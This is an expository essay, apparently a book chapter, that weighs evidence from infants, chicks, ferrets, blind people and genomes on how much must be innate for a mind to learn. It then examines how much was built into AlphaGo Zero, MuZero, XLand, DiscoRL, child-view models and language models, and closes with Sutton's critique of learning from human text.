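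Later attempts had mixed results. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants preferred the full swing even when there was no block, perhaps because they liked watching more movement. Baillargeon had found no such preference in her own tests without a block.

Karen Wynn's 1992 study of number has had a similar history. Five-month-olds watched a screen hide a doll on a stage, then a hand add a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll. Another laboratory failed to replicate this in 2000. A 2017 analysis of 26 samples, totaling 550 infants, found a real but modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and reported that some negative results had probably gone unpublished. The infants may have been tracking two objects without doing any arithmetic.

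A famous finding about social judgement has replicated less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character struggling up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it back. Of the 28 infants, 26 then reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. In a later replication by 37 laboratories, only 49% of 567 infants chose the helper.

The psychologists who defend "core knowledge" rely on many experiments besides these. Susan Carey proposes three innate systems, for objects, agents and number. Each has some concepts and principles of its own, such as that an object follows a continuous path and doesn't vanish from one place and reappear in another. Spelke proposes six:

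- objects
- number
- places, meaning the lasting layout of the ground
- forms, originally the shapes and uses of plants
- agents, who act on their intentions
- social beings, who share experiences and form bonds

Both think learning then goes far beyond this core. Spelke thinks language does much to combine the systems, because words let people connect movable objects and fixed places in a single thought.

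Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, think Spelke's six systems are too few. Spelke worries that a mind that could freely combine many innate concepts would have too many possible thoughts to search. Margolis and Laurence reply that the poverty of the stimulus calls for more innate structure to guide the search. In their book they also cite cases in which animals learn some connections much more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that were then made ill avoided the flavour, and rats that got an electric shock avoided the lights and noise. A learner with no expectations would have linked both signals to both punishments.

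The empiricist reply that one source of knowledge is simpler than two is weak in biology, because spiders spin webs without learning how and the rest of the body is full of specialised organs. A better reply is that most of these infants had already had time to learn. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, estimates that even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds.

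### Chicks in a virtual world

Experiments on newly hatched chicks avoid this problem. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which also trained networks on a chick's view of the world, explains that chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a caregiver, so experimenters can control everything they see. Chicks also imprint, treating the first conspicuous moving thing they see as a parent and staying close to it. If a chick hatches in a chamber whose only object is on a video screen, experimenters can later show it two objects and measure which one it prefers. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* notes that human newborns can complete only a few trials, whereas automated chambers record a chick day and night.

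*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports three experiments of this kind, lasting up to two weeks. Each chick lived with a single virtual object, shown either as a solid-looking object or as a line drawing. The object turned through 60 degrees in one experiment and 360 in another. Chicks raised with solid-looking objects learned to recognise them, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not.

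A chick can learn to recognise an object from very little experience, far less than the millions of labelled pictures that engineers often use, but it has to be the right kind of experience. Something in the chick's initial state makes it easy to learn from surfaces and hard to learn from outlines.

Chicks can also keep track of things they can't see. In 2009 Rosa Rugani and colleagues worked with chicks a few days old that had grown up with small objects. As the chicks watched, the experimenters hid two groups of these objects behind separate screens. The chicks usually went to the larger group, even after the experimenters had moved objects from one screen to the other. This is stronger evidence for an innate basis for objects and number in chicks than looking times are in babies. But evolution may have left more for human babies to learn, since they don't have to fend for themselves almost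 at once, as chicks do.

### Seeing with the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for general learning comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. Signals from the ears normally reach the auditory cortex through a relay station in the middle of the brain. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT cut off the relay station's usual inputs, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory cortex then received visual signals as it developed.

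In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together, in some places arranged like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angles as cells in normal visual cortex. The map of preferred angles was less orderly, with about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The long-range connections within the rewired cortex had also become more like those of visual cortex, although the surgery had not touched them.

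Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a test of whether the ferrets saw lights or heard them as sounds. An older theory predicted they would hear them, because it held that activity in auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound, much as pressing on your closed eyelid makes you see flashes. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, as they had learned to do for light. Through the rewired pathway they could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

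In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept that the ferrets used the rewired auditory cortex to respond to lights, because the animals largely stopped responding to lights when researchers destroyed it but still responded to sounds. But they deny that this cortex had taken on a new kind of computation. Auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuits, and nobody showed that the ferrets could use the angle-sensitive cells to guide their behaviour. It is also unknown whether the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which has a quite different structure.

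This criticism does little to weaken the case for a general learning rule. If sensory areas perform the same operation on whatever signals reach them, that is what one would expect from a rule common to all the senses. But the experiment doesn't show that such a rule could produce grammar or a concept of number, or that it could work without the wiring that delivers orderly signals to it.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

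People who are blind from birth offer a natural version of the experiment. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review evidence that they use "visual" cortex for touch, hearing, language, mathematics and mental control. This cortex responds more strongly to grammatically complex sentences, and people with stronger responses do better on grammar tests. Makin and Krakauer discuss another experiment, in which magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille.

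One explanation is that cortex can take on almost any job early in life, depending on what information reaches it. This would explain why the effects on language and mathematics are usually stronger in people blind from birth than in people who lost their sight as adults. The other explanation is that each area keeps its normal task but gets its information from another sense. For example, a region that sighted people use to see motion responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* found similar categories of things in the same region in sighted people, whether they saw or heard them, and in blind people. It also mentions a region that helps blind people with subtraction but not multiplication, perhaps because subtraction involves something like moving along a line.

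Makin and Krakauer take the second view further, arguing that blindness mostly strengthens connections that sighted people also have. Xiao and colleagues reply that stronger connections seem too little to explain responses that vary with the grammar of a sentence or the difficulty of a sum. That reply is reasonable, but even the most flexible visual cortex receives language from areas that already process it. Brain damage around birth suggests tighter limits on reorganization. Children who lose the usual language areas in the left hemisphere sometimes learn to talk well using the matching areas on the right, which already help with language in most people. But many children who have strokes that early have lifelong difficulties.

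### What children may learn from other people

Abilities that look innate might instead come from culture. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn ways of thinking from one another, as well as facts. These include imitation, language and the ability to work out what others believe. She compares these abilities to reading. Literate adults read quickly and automatically, and have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words. Yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, so that patch can't have evolved for reading. A specialised brain area is therefore weak evidence that an ability is innate.

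Imitation is Heyes's best-developed case. Psychologists had long thought that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks, showing them 11 models to copy, and found that the infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else. Defenders of newborn imitation have reanalysed the data and disagree. Byrnes mentions a rival explanation, that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Heyes thinks children learn to imitate by linking the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it, partly because adults constantly copy them.

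Evidence about mindreading comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language from the late 1970s onwards. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and their predictions had improved. This suggests that people learn at least part of mindreading through language, though the first signers must already have understood a good deal about one another to create a language.

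Heyes believes evolution gave people stronger general learning and memory, more tolerance of others, and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. On her account, children need fairly little built in, but they do need other people who already have the skills.

### What fits in a genome

Anything innate has to come from the fertilised egg, mostly through its genes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the amount of information the human genome can hold with the amount needed to specify every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about a thousand connections. Picking out one neuron takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. The table adds the same calculation for a roundworm, whose nervous system is almost identical from one animal to the next.

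| | Roundworm | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 302 | about 10¹¹ |
| Connections | about 7,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | about 8 | about 37 |
| Bits to list every connection | about 58,000 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | about 2 × 10⁸ | about 6 × 10⁹ |

The worm's genome is easily large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The human genome, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, is about 600,000 times too small to do the same for the human brain, even if it encoded nothing else.

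This rules out a blueprint that lists each connection separately, but it leaves room for a great deal of innate structure, because a short rule can specify a vast number of connections. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire an entire brain, though not a useful one. A megabyte of more complex rules would take up little more than a thousandth of the genome. So we can't tell from this arithmetic whether children start with six core systems, sixty or none.

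Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours. If two species end up equally capable, the one that is nearly ready at birth will outcompete the one that needs a month of learning. Like Silver and colleagues, he expects learning to be an advantage where the world varies too much for genes to adapt in time.

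Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so evidence from burrowing mice applies only imperfectly to children. Zador expects innate and learned parts to work together even in people. For example, genes would set up a brain region suited to faces, and experience would teach a person to recognize particular faces.

### A cortex that learns and a brainstem that steers

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless at first and improves only with experience. In his view, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which make up most of the rest, work from birth and contain specific instincts that evolution built in.

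A cortex that learns from scratch still starts with learning rules, a large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each area learns. Part of Byrnes's evidence for learning from scratch is that different areas of cortex look alike, which would be odd if each contained its own innate knowledge. He also points to about 50 billion tiny cells in the cerebellum that appear to mix their inputs partly at random, so anything that receives their output would have to learn what it means before using it. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly also looks for a general-purpose learning algorithm in the cortex.

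Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) describes how the innate part of the brain steers the rest. Suppose mice need to run from birds to survive. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent a dark shape growing overhead, but genes can't wire the neurons that represent it to the legs, because which neurons those are isn't fixed in advance. The brainstem therefore has its own simple visual system, which detects such shapes and directly triggers running away. The brainstem also sends rewards to the cortex. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning rules in their cortex, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, and the person's might reward gaining status. Some instincts may work only with the help of learning. A young bird could have an innate sense of what a good song sounds like, then learn to produce one by trial and error.

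Experiments on monkeys give this view some support. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas in their cortex, though they developed areas for other things. But these monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brainstem directs attention to faces from birth. An earlier study of monkeys raised without seeing faces had found the opposite preference.

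The proposal is hard to refute with evidence from infants. If a newborn does something clever, Byrnes can doubt the experiment, credit the brainstem, or suppose that the cortex learned it in the womb. Each explanation is sometimes right. An ability that depends on the cortex and appears without any relevant experience would count strongly against him, but few experiments have checked both conditions. He also admits that he chose this view largely because it has explained so much else for him, which is a reason to take it seriously but not an independent test.

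### What makes an environment rich?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, doubts that a good upbringing could turn a machine into something like a child. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) is named after a television story in which a captain takes the control lever from an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, and his own ship can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks parents' words and kindness likewise depend on evolved machinery in the child that responds to them. In his view, we overlook this machinery because every child has it, and notice what parents do because it varies from one family to another.

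His biological example is an animal that grows thick fur when the weather turns cold. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its fur. Similarly, children need built-in machinery to absorb culture, and a lizard, which lacks it, would learn nothing from the same teaching.

In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, Donald, treating them alike as far as they could. After nine months, Gua had learned to follow many spoken instructions but had not said a word, and Donald had begun to imitate her food calls.

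However, the fur example shows less about learning than about fixed responses. An animal with a separate response to each kind of weather needs machinery for each response, but a general learning rule doesn't, as the one-weight learner shows. Language models also learn a great deal of human culture without a child's evolved instincts, so those instincts can't be the only machinery that works. Yudkowsky is right that some machinery is necessary, but it may be much simpler than what it eventually learns.

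How rich an environment is therefore depends on what the learner can sense, what it notices and what it finds rewarding, all of which belong to its initial state. Gua and Donald lived in the same house, but only Donald's brain was prepared to learn speech there. Byrnes thinks a general learner would need at least a curiosity drive, and that even this might not be enough. A curious machine with no other guidance could keep finding patterns in the shapes of clouds forever and never take an interest in people.

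He suspects that a tendency to attend to language and human activity would fix this, and that engineers could supply it with a simple speech detector. Kindness may be much harder to build in. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both think that a child responds to loving parents through social instincts that nobody knows how to program. But Byrnes doubts that intelligence depends on those instincts, because some people who seem to lack guilt and sympathy still reason and plan very well. If he is right, a learner could need very little built-in machinery to become a thinker, and a good upbringing would not be enough to make it kind.

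## What have machines learned when little was built in?

Engineers can remove parts of a machine's initial state and retrain it to see how much it learns without them, but nobody can raise a child without its instincts. DeepMind did this with three game-playing programs between 2017 and 2019. Each had less built in than the one before, and none of them learned from human games.

### Learning Go by self-play

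The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 had learned partly by imitating expert players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that looks at the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The weights start out random, and training repeats these steps:

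1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, plus moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It stops at a position the search hasn't seen before, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program plays a move that the simulations tried often.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
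4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards the search's, and its estimates towards the actual result.
5. The new network takes over self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

Say the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the positions after A turn out badly, so the search tries A 400 times and B 1,200 times. The network's targets for this position are then 25% and 75%. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

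(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's estimate, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. The second part of the loss is 0.81 in this example, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. The next search then starts from better guesses and improves on those.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then replaced some of them with its own variations. Ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

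DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same learning method but started from human games and used hand-designed features. Human examples were evidently unnecessary for playing Go at this level.

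*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of the method that learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. The same settings worked for all three games, with a separate network for each.

| Program | Game | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
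| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Go | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Go | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

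Stockfish, a leading chess program full of hand-written knowledge, examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong, though "general" here covers only three board games in which both players can see everything.

### What the programmers supplied

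Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus objects that its programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolution and tree search, a procedure for exploring moves and replies. They had also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a Go position's value. He thinks DeepMind's earlier Atari player came closer to a blank slate, because it received only the screen, the score and the joystick's possible moves. He suspects the Atari player would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero shows the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

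Some of the built-in knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board, even in Go, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, though AlphaZero had played about four times as many training games. Its designers laid out its possible chess moves on a grid like the board. When they tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost the same.

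The rules were a bigger piece of built-in knowledge. AlphaZero used them during its search to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to and whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced all three uses with a model that its program, MuZero, had to learn. One part of MuZero's network turns the board into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and an imagined move, and calculates a new set. A third predicts good moves and the likely winner from any such set. Training makes these predictions accurate for up to five imagined moves ahead. The numbers don't have to describe a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

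MuZero's search can include illegal moves or continue after checkmate. It rarely tries illegal moves, because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never happen in real games. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly beat it at Go, and set a new record for average score across 57 Atari games.

This result counts against one of Marcus's predictions. He had written that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems had. MuZero handled both with essentially one method and less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had. It still received the legal moves for the position actually on the board and the result of each game. That seems a reasonable amount of help, since people usually learn a game from someone who tells them the rules.

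MuZero doesn't answer the objection about tree search, because its programmers wrote that part too. Marcus takes the need for tree search as new evidence for nativists like Chomsky, who think children need innate machinery for handling trees to learn grammar. But a tree of possible moves is a way to compare the consequences of choices, which is useful in any subject, so the need for one doesn't seem to be evidence about grammar.

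His complaint about flexibility is harder to dismiss. A person who knows Go can play on a larger board or try to lose. Each of these networks had learned one game on one board size, and would probably have needed retraining to do either.

### Worlds that keep changing the task

With XLand, DeepMind tried to train an agent on so many tasks that it could handle new ones. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world in which each agent has a first-person view and is given a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a reward at every moment when the goal is met. People supplied the physics, three colours, four shapes of object and a few relations, including "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". Software combined these into a vast number of games. In hide and seek,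 for example, one player's goal is to see the other, who must avoid being seen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks didn't work, so the researchers added a process that kept changing the tasks to suit the agents' current abilities. They also had each generation of agents begin by imitating the previous one. After playing 700,000 different games, the final agent earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. It could play hide and seek and capture the flag without having trained on either.

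Earning some reward is a weak test, and the agent often passed it crudely, by moving things around until it recognised that it had reached its goal. But its earlier training helped it learn harder tasks. Another 100 million steps of training on one new task, about five months of play at normal speed, often improved its score greatly, while agents that started from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely.

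*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added hidden rules to this world. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear in their place. The player has to discover these rules by experiment. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights don't change. After training, it could work out a new task within minutes, about as fast as people who had practised in the same world. Gradient descent had produced a system with its own way of learning, as it did in the language model that learned "dax", but this time without any human text.

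The team attributes this to a huge and varied range of tasks, a transformer that gave the agent access to its past experience, and a process that picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. An agent with a simpler memory that lacked attention failed to adapt. People designed all three, as well as the pieces used to build every task. Because of this, although XLand contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, none would teach an agent to read or keep a promise.

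### Learning the learning rule

The agents in XLand learned by a rule that people had written, but a machine can also learn its learning rule. The one-weight learner had a fixed step size of 0.1. Suppose an outer procedure practises on many unit conversions, all with x = 1, and adjusts the step size to minimise the error after one update. Each update multiplies the error by 1 minus the step size, so the outer procedure raises the step size towards 1. With a step size of 1, the learner learns any new conversion from a single example.

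But if this learner then sees a five-mile journey, the update multiplies its error by −24, whereas the original rule would multiply it by only −1.5. The new rule works better than the original in the environment that shaped it, but much worse outside it.

DiscoRL, the discovered rule that beat human-designed ones on Atari games, came from this idea (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). It is itself a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and determines how the agent should change.

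1. The rule starts with random weights, so it gives useless instructions.
2. A large population of agents plays many different games, and every agent learns by this rule.
3. The outer procedure measures how much reward the agents earn after following the instructions.
4. Gradient descent works backwards through the agents' updates to find changes to the rule that would have made them earn more.
5. The process repeats with the improved rule.

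Human-designed rules often train an agent to predict its future reward, as temporal-difference learning does. Agents trained with DiscoRL also make predictions that have no assigned meaning, and how to use them is discovered as part of the rule. Some of these predictions came to anticipate large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions. The rule improved when the researchers used more varied and complex games to discover it.

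A learning algorithm can itself be learned. DiscoRL was produced by an outer learning procedure, and it then serves as the learning algorithm for a new agent that has yet to play a game. In terms of Turing's comparison, DiscoRL looked like the Constitution but is a statute passed under another constitution, which people wrote by choosing gradient descent, reward and the games. Evolution similarly produced whatever learning rules a newborn's brain contains.

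The choice of games therefore matters more than before. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a forerunner of this work, suggested that researchers might design sets of environments instead of algorithms. It also warned that the resulting rule could pick up unintended biases from those environments, as happened with the step size of 1. DiscoRL's most capable version came from 103 games, all designed by people.

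In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to do without human-designed games. In each of Gaspard's games, random neural networks determine how a list of 32 numbers changes after each of four actions, and how much reward follows. A screening test removed games in which a standard learner couldn't beat simple patterns of moves. Gaspard then trained a rule on sixteen of the remaining games for about 225 million steps.

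Agents with the trained rule did better than agents with the untrained one on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. On four random games that the rule hadn't trained on, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's Atari player. But DQN beat it on all six human-designed games.

It falls behind on Acrobot, in which an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a certain height. Scores are negative because the agent loses a point for every step before it reaches that height.

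| Rule, after 4 million steps | Average score on Acrobot |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | −499 |
| Trained on random games | −227 |
| DiscoRL, trained on 103 human-designed games | −97 |
| DQN | −82 |

The arm has to build up momentum before anything good happens, and Gaspard's random games may offer little practice at this because they give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps. The rule was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents using it scored nearly as well as DQN, while the other two did far worse than agents with the untrained rule. A single run can't show whether more training or more varied games would fix these problems. Disco57, an earlier version of DiscoRL, took about 34 billion steps to discover, roughly 150 times as many as Gaspard could run.

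### A child's share of experience

Self-play gives a learner far more practice than a person could get. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for eighty years would play about 292,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. Researchers interested in how children learn have therefore trained networks on recordings of what one child saw and heard.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore on its head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life and included 37,500 utterances, mostly by adults. The network learned to match each utterance with what the camera recorded at the same moment. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.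 CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances before training, so that they no longer matched the video, the network did little better than chance.

The network had help from people in two ways. Transcribers had already separated the speech into words, which infants have to do for themselves. The camera also pointed wherever the child turned its head, so the child's interests partly determined the training data. The network learned mostly names for things, which are a small part of language. It got about 35% right when tested on pictures of isolated objects from outside the recordings.

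Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, also in 2024, left out the words and trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video. Averaged over several tests, the best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Other networks, which had to fill in missing parts of a picture, got an object's rough outline and colour right but did poorly on details. Recordings from two other children gave similar results. These networks had no built-in concept of an object, so a general learner can evidently acquire a good deal of visual ability from a small sample of what a child sees.

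For a closer comparison, the researchers who raised chicks with a single virtual object rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine and trained networks on what a chick would see as it moved around. The networks that best matched the chicks used learning rules that treat views close together in time as views of the same thing. Like the chicks, these networks could recognise the object from new angles, and they tended to do worse at the same angles. But the researchers had to train a small classifier on labelled pictures to read out the networks' answers. A chick doesn't need this extra training because it already has a drive to approach the object it has imprinted on.

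Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited people to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by age thirteen. A harder category allows only 10 million. One test gives the model pairs of sentences and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs test forbidden questions like the one about Selim's car and bike. The winner of the 2023 round got about 85% of the pairs right, close to the roughly 89% that people get.

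That result challenges the claim that children need innate machinery specific to language, because the winner was a form of transformer with no built-in grammar. But it had gone through its training text hundreds of times, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. Much of the text was also written language rather than speech to children, and children know most of their grammar long before they are thirteen.

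The 2024 round drew 31 entries. The winning model was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, and entries that used more computing power generally did better. In a category that supplied pictures as well as words, no entry beat the organisers' own models. People expect children to learn words more easily when they can see what the words refer to, so either the pictures were poor substitutes for a child's surroundings or the models couldn't make good use of them.

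### What is holding these systems back?

A learner may fall short because its learning rule is poor, its environment is poor, it has had too little experience, or too little was built into its initial state. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

DeepMind tested the effect of the initial state by training four networks on the same collection of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to a newer type of convolutional network raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by more than 600 points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and estimate who would win added about 600 more. These gains were large, since a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and they came from the architecture alone.

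The learning procedure mattered too. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search and the training based on it with a standard method, but kept the network size and the amount of training the same. The new version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

Experience is harder to test, because nobody has a recording of everything a child sees. In 2023 Orhan trained networks on up to 5,000 hours of video resembling human experience and projected the trend. He estimated that a general learner would recognise objects in photographs about as well as people do if it had a larger network, sharper pictures and about 20,000 hours of video, which is less than a child has seen by the age of five. If he is right, the child-view models mainly lack data and computing power, at least for recognising objects.

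But giving machines more experience wouldn't explain how people learn so quickly. A version of MuZero designed to need less practice still played each Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. The people whose scores set the human benchmark had practised for about two hours. They also already knew about ladders, keys and enemies, so a fair comparison would need a machine that had learned about such things elsewhere.

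To test the environment's role, Gaspard suggests training one rule on a fixed set of games and another on a constant supply of new ones, for the same total number of steps. If the second rule does better on Acrobot, lack of variety was part of the problem. If neither improves, the random games may lack something that human-designed games contain.

Chicks raised with line drawings didn't learn to recognise objects. Researchers could test what is missing from the initial state by training networks on the same drawings. If the networks also fail, the drawings probably don't carry enough information for a general learner. If the networks succeed, something in the chick's initial state must make it depend on surfaces.

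A similar experiment could measure how much the child-view models depend on the child having chosen where to point the camera. Two agents could start with the same network and learning rule in the same simulated home, each controlling its own camera. One would have only a drive to seek out whatever it can learn to predict better, and the other would also have a simple attraction to faces and voices. If only the second learned words, the first would have lacked something like the instincts that Byrnes assigns to the brainstem.

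## How much do language models owe to human text?

The most capable language models learned from far more human text than any child could hear or read. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child might encounter by age thirteen. People wrote most of this text, and they had already worked out a great deal about primes, diseases and one another. The success of these models is therefore evidence about a general learning rule applied to a record of human thought, and it is hard to tell how much of that success is due to the record.

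### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, its loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. Doing a calculation is the best way to predict its last line, so good prediction takes more than grammar.

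Companies usually teach the model next to hold a conversation, from examples. They then apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that have to pass tests. DeepSeek's version works like this:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, say 16.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
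3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent makes every token in the solutions with positive scores more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

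Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining makes that possible. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write one particular 20-token solution about once in 10⁹⁴ tries. Even if a trillion different wordings were acceptable, it would never produce a success to learn from. Reinforcement learning adds a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote.

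### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton thinks learning from human text is the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said large language models are "about mimicking people" and not about working out what to do. In his view, they learn from examples of what people did in particular situations, not from experience, which for him means doing something and seeing what follows. Those examples let them predict what someone would say, whereas a model of the world would let them predict what will happen.

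Sutton also thinks these models have no goal, and he considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal about the world, because the model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive.

Sutton argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth to learn from. Patel had called imitation a good prior, meaning a sensible starting point for later learning. Sutton rejected this too, on the grounds that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, and something has to be able to confirm or correct it.

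Suppose 90 of every 100 old astronomy books say that comets are vapours in the atmosphere. A model trained on them gets the lowest loss by giving that claim a probability of 90%, and it has no observations of comets to correct it. A learner that could measure a comet's distance would find out that those books were wrong.

Patel answered that a model can predict in words how a user will respond, and that when an approach to a mathematics problem fails, it often detects the failure and starts again. Sutton wasn't satisfied, because an unexpected reply doesn't change what the model has learned. They had the same disagreement about continual learning, over whether changes in the context count as learning.

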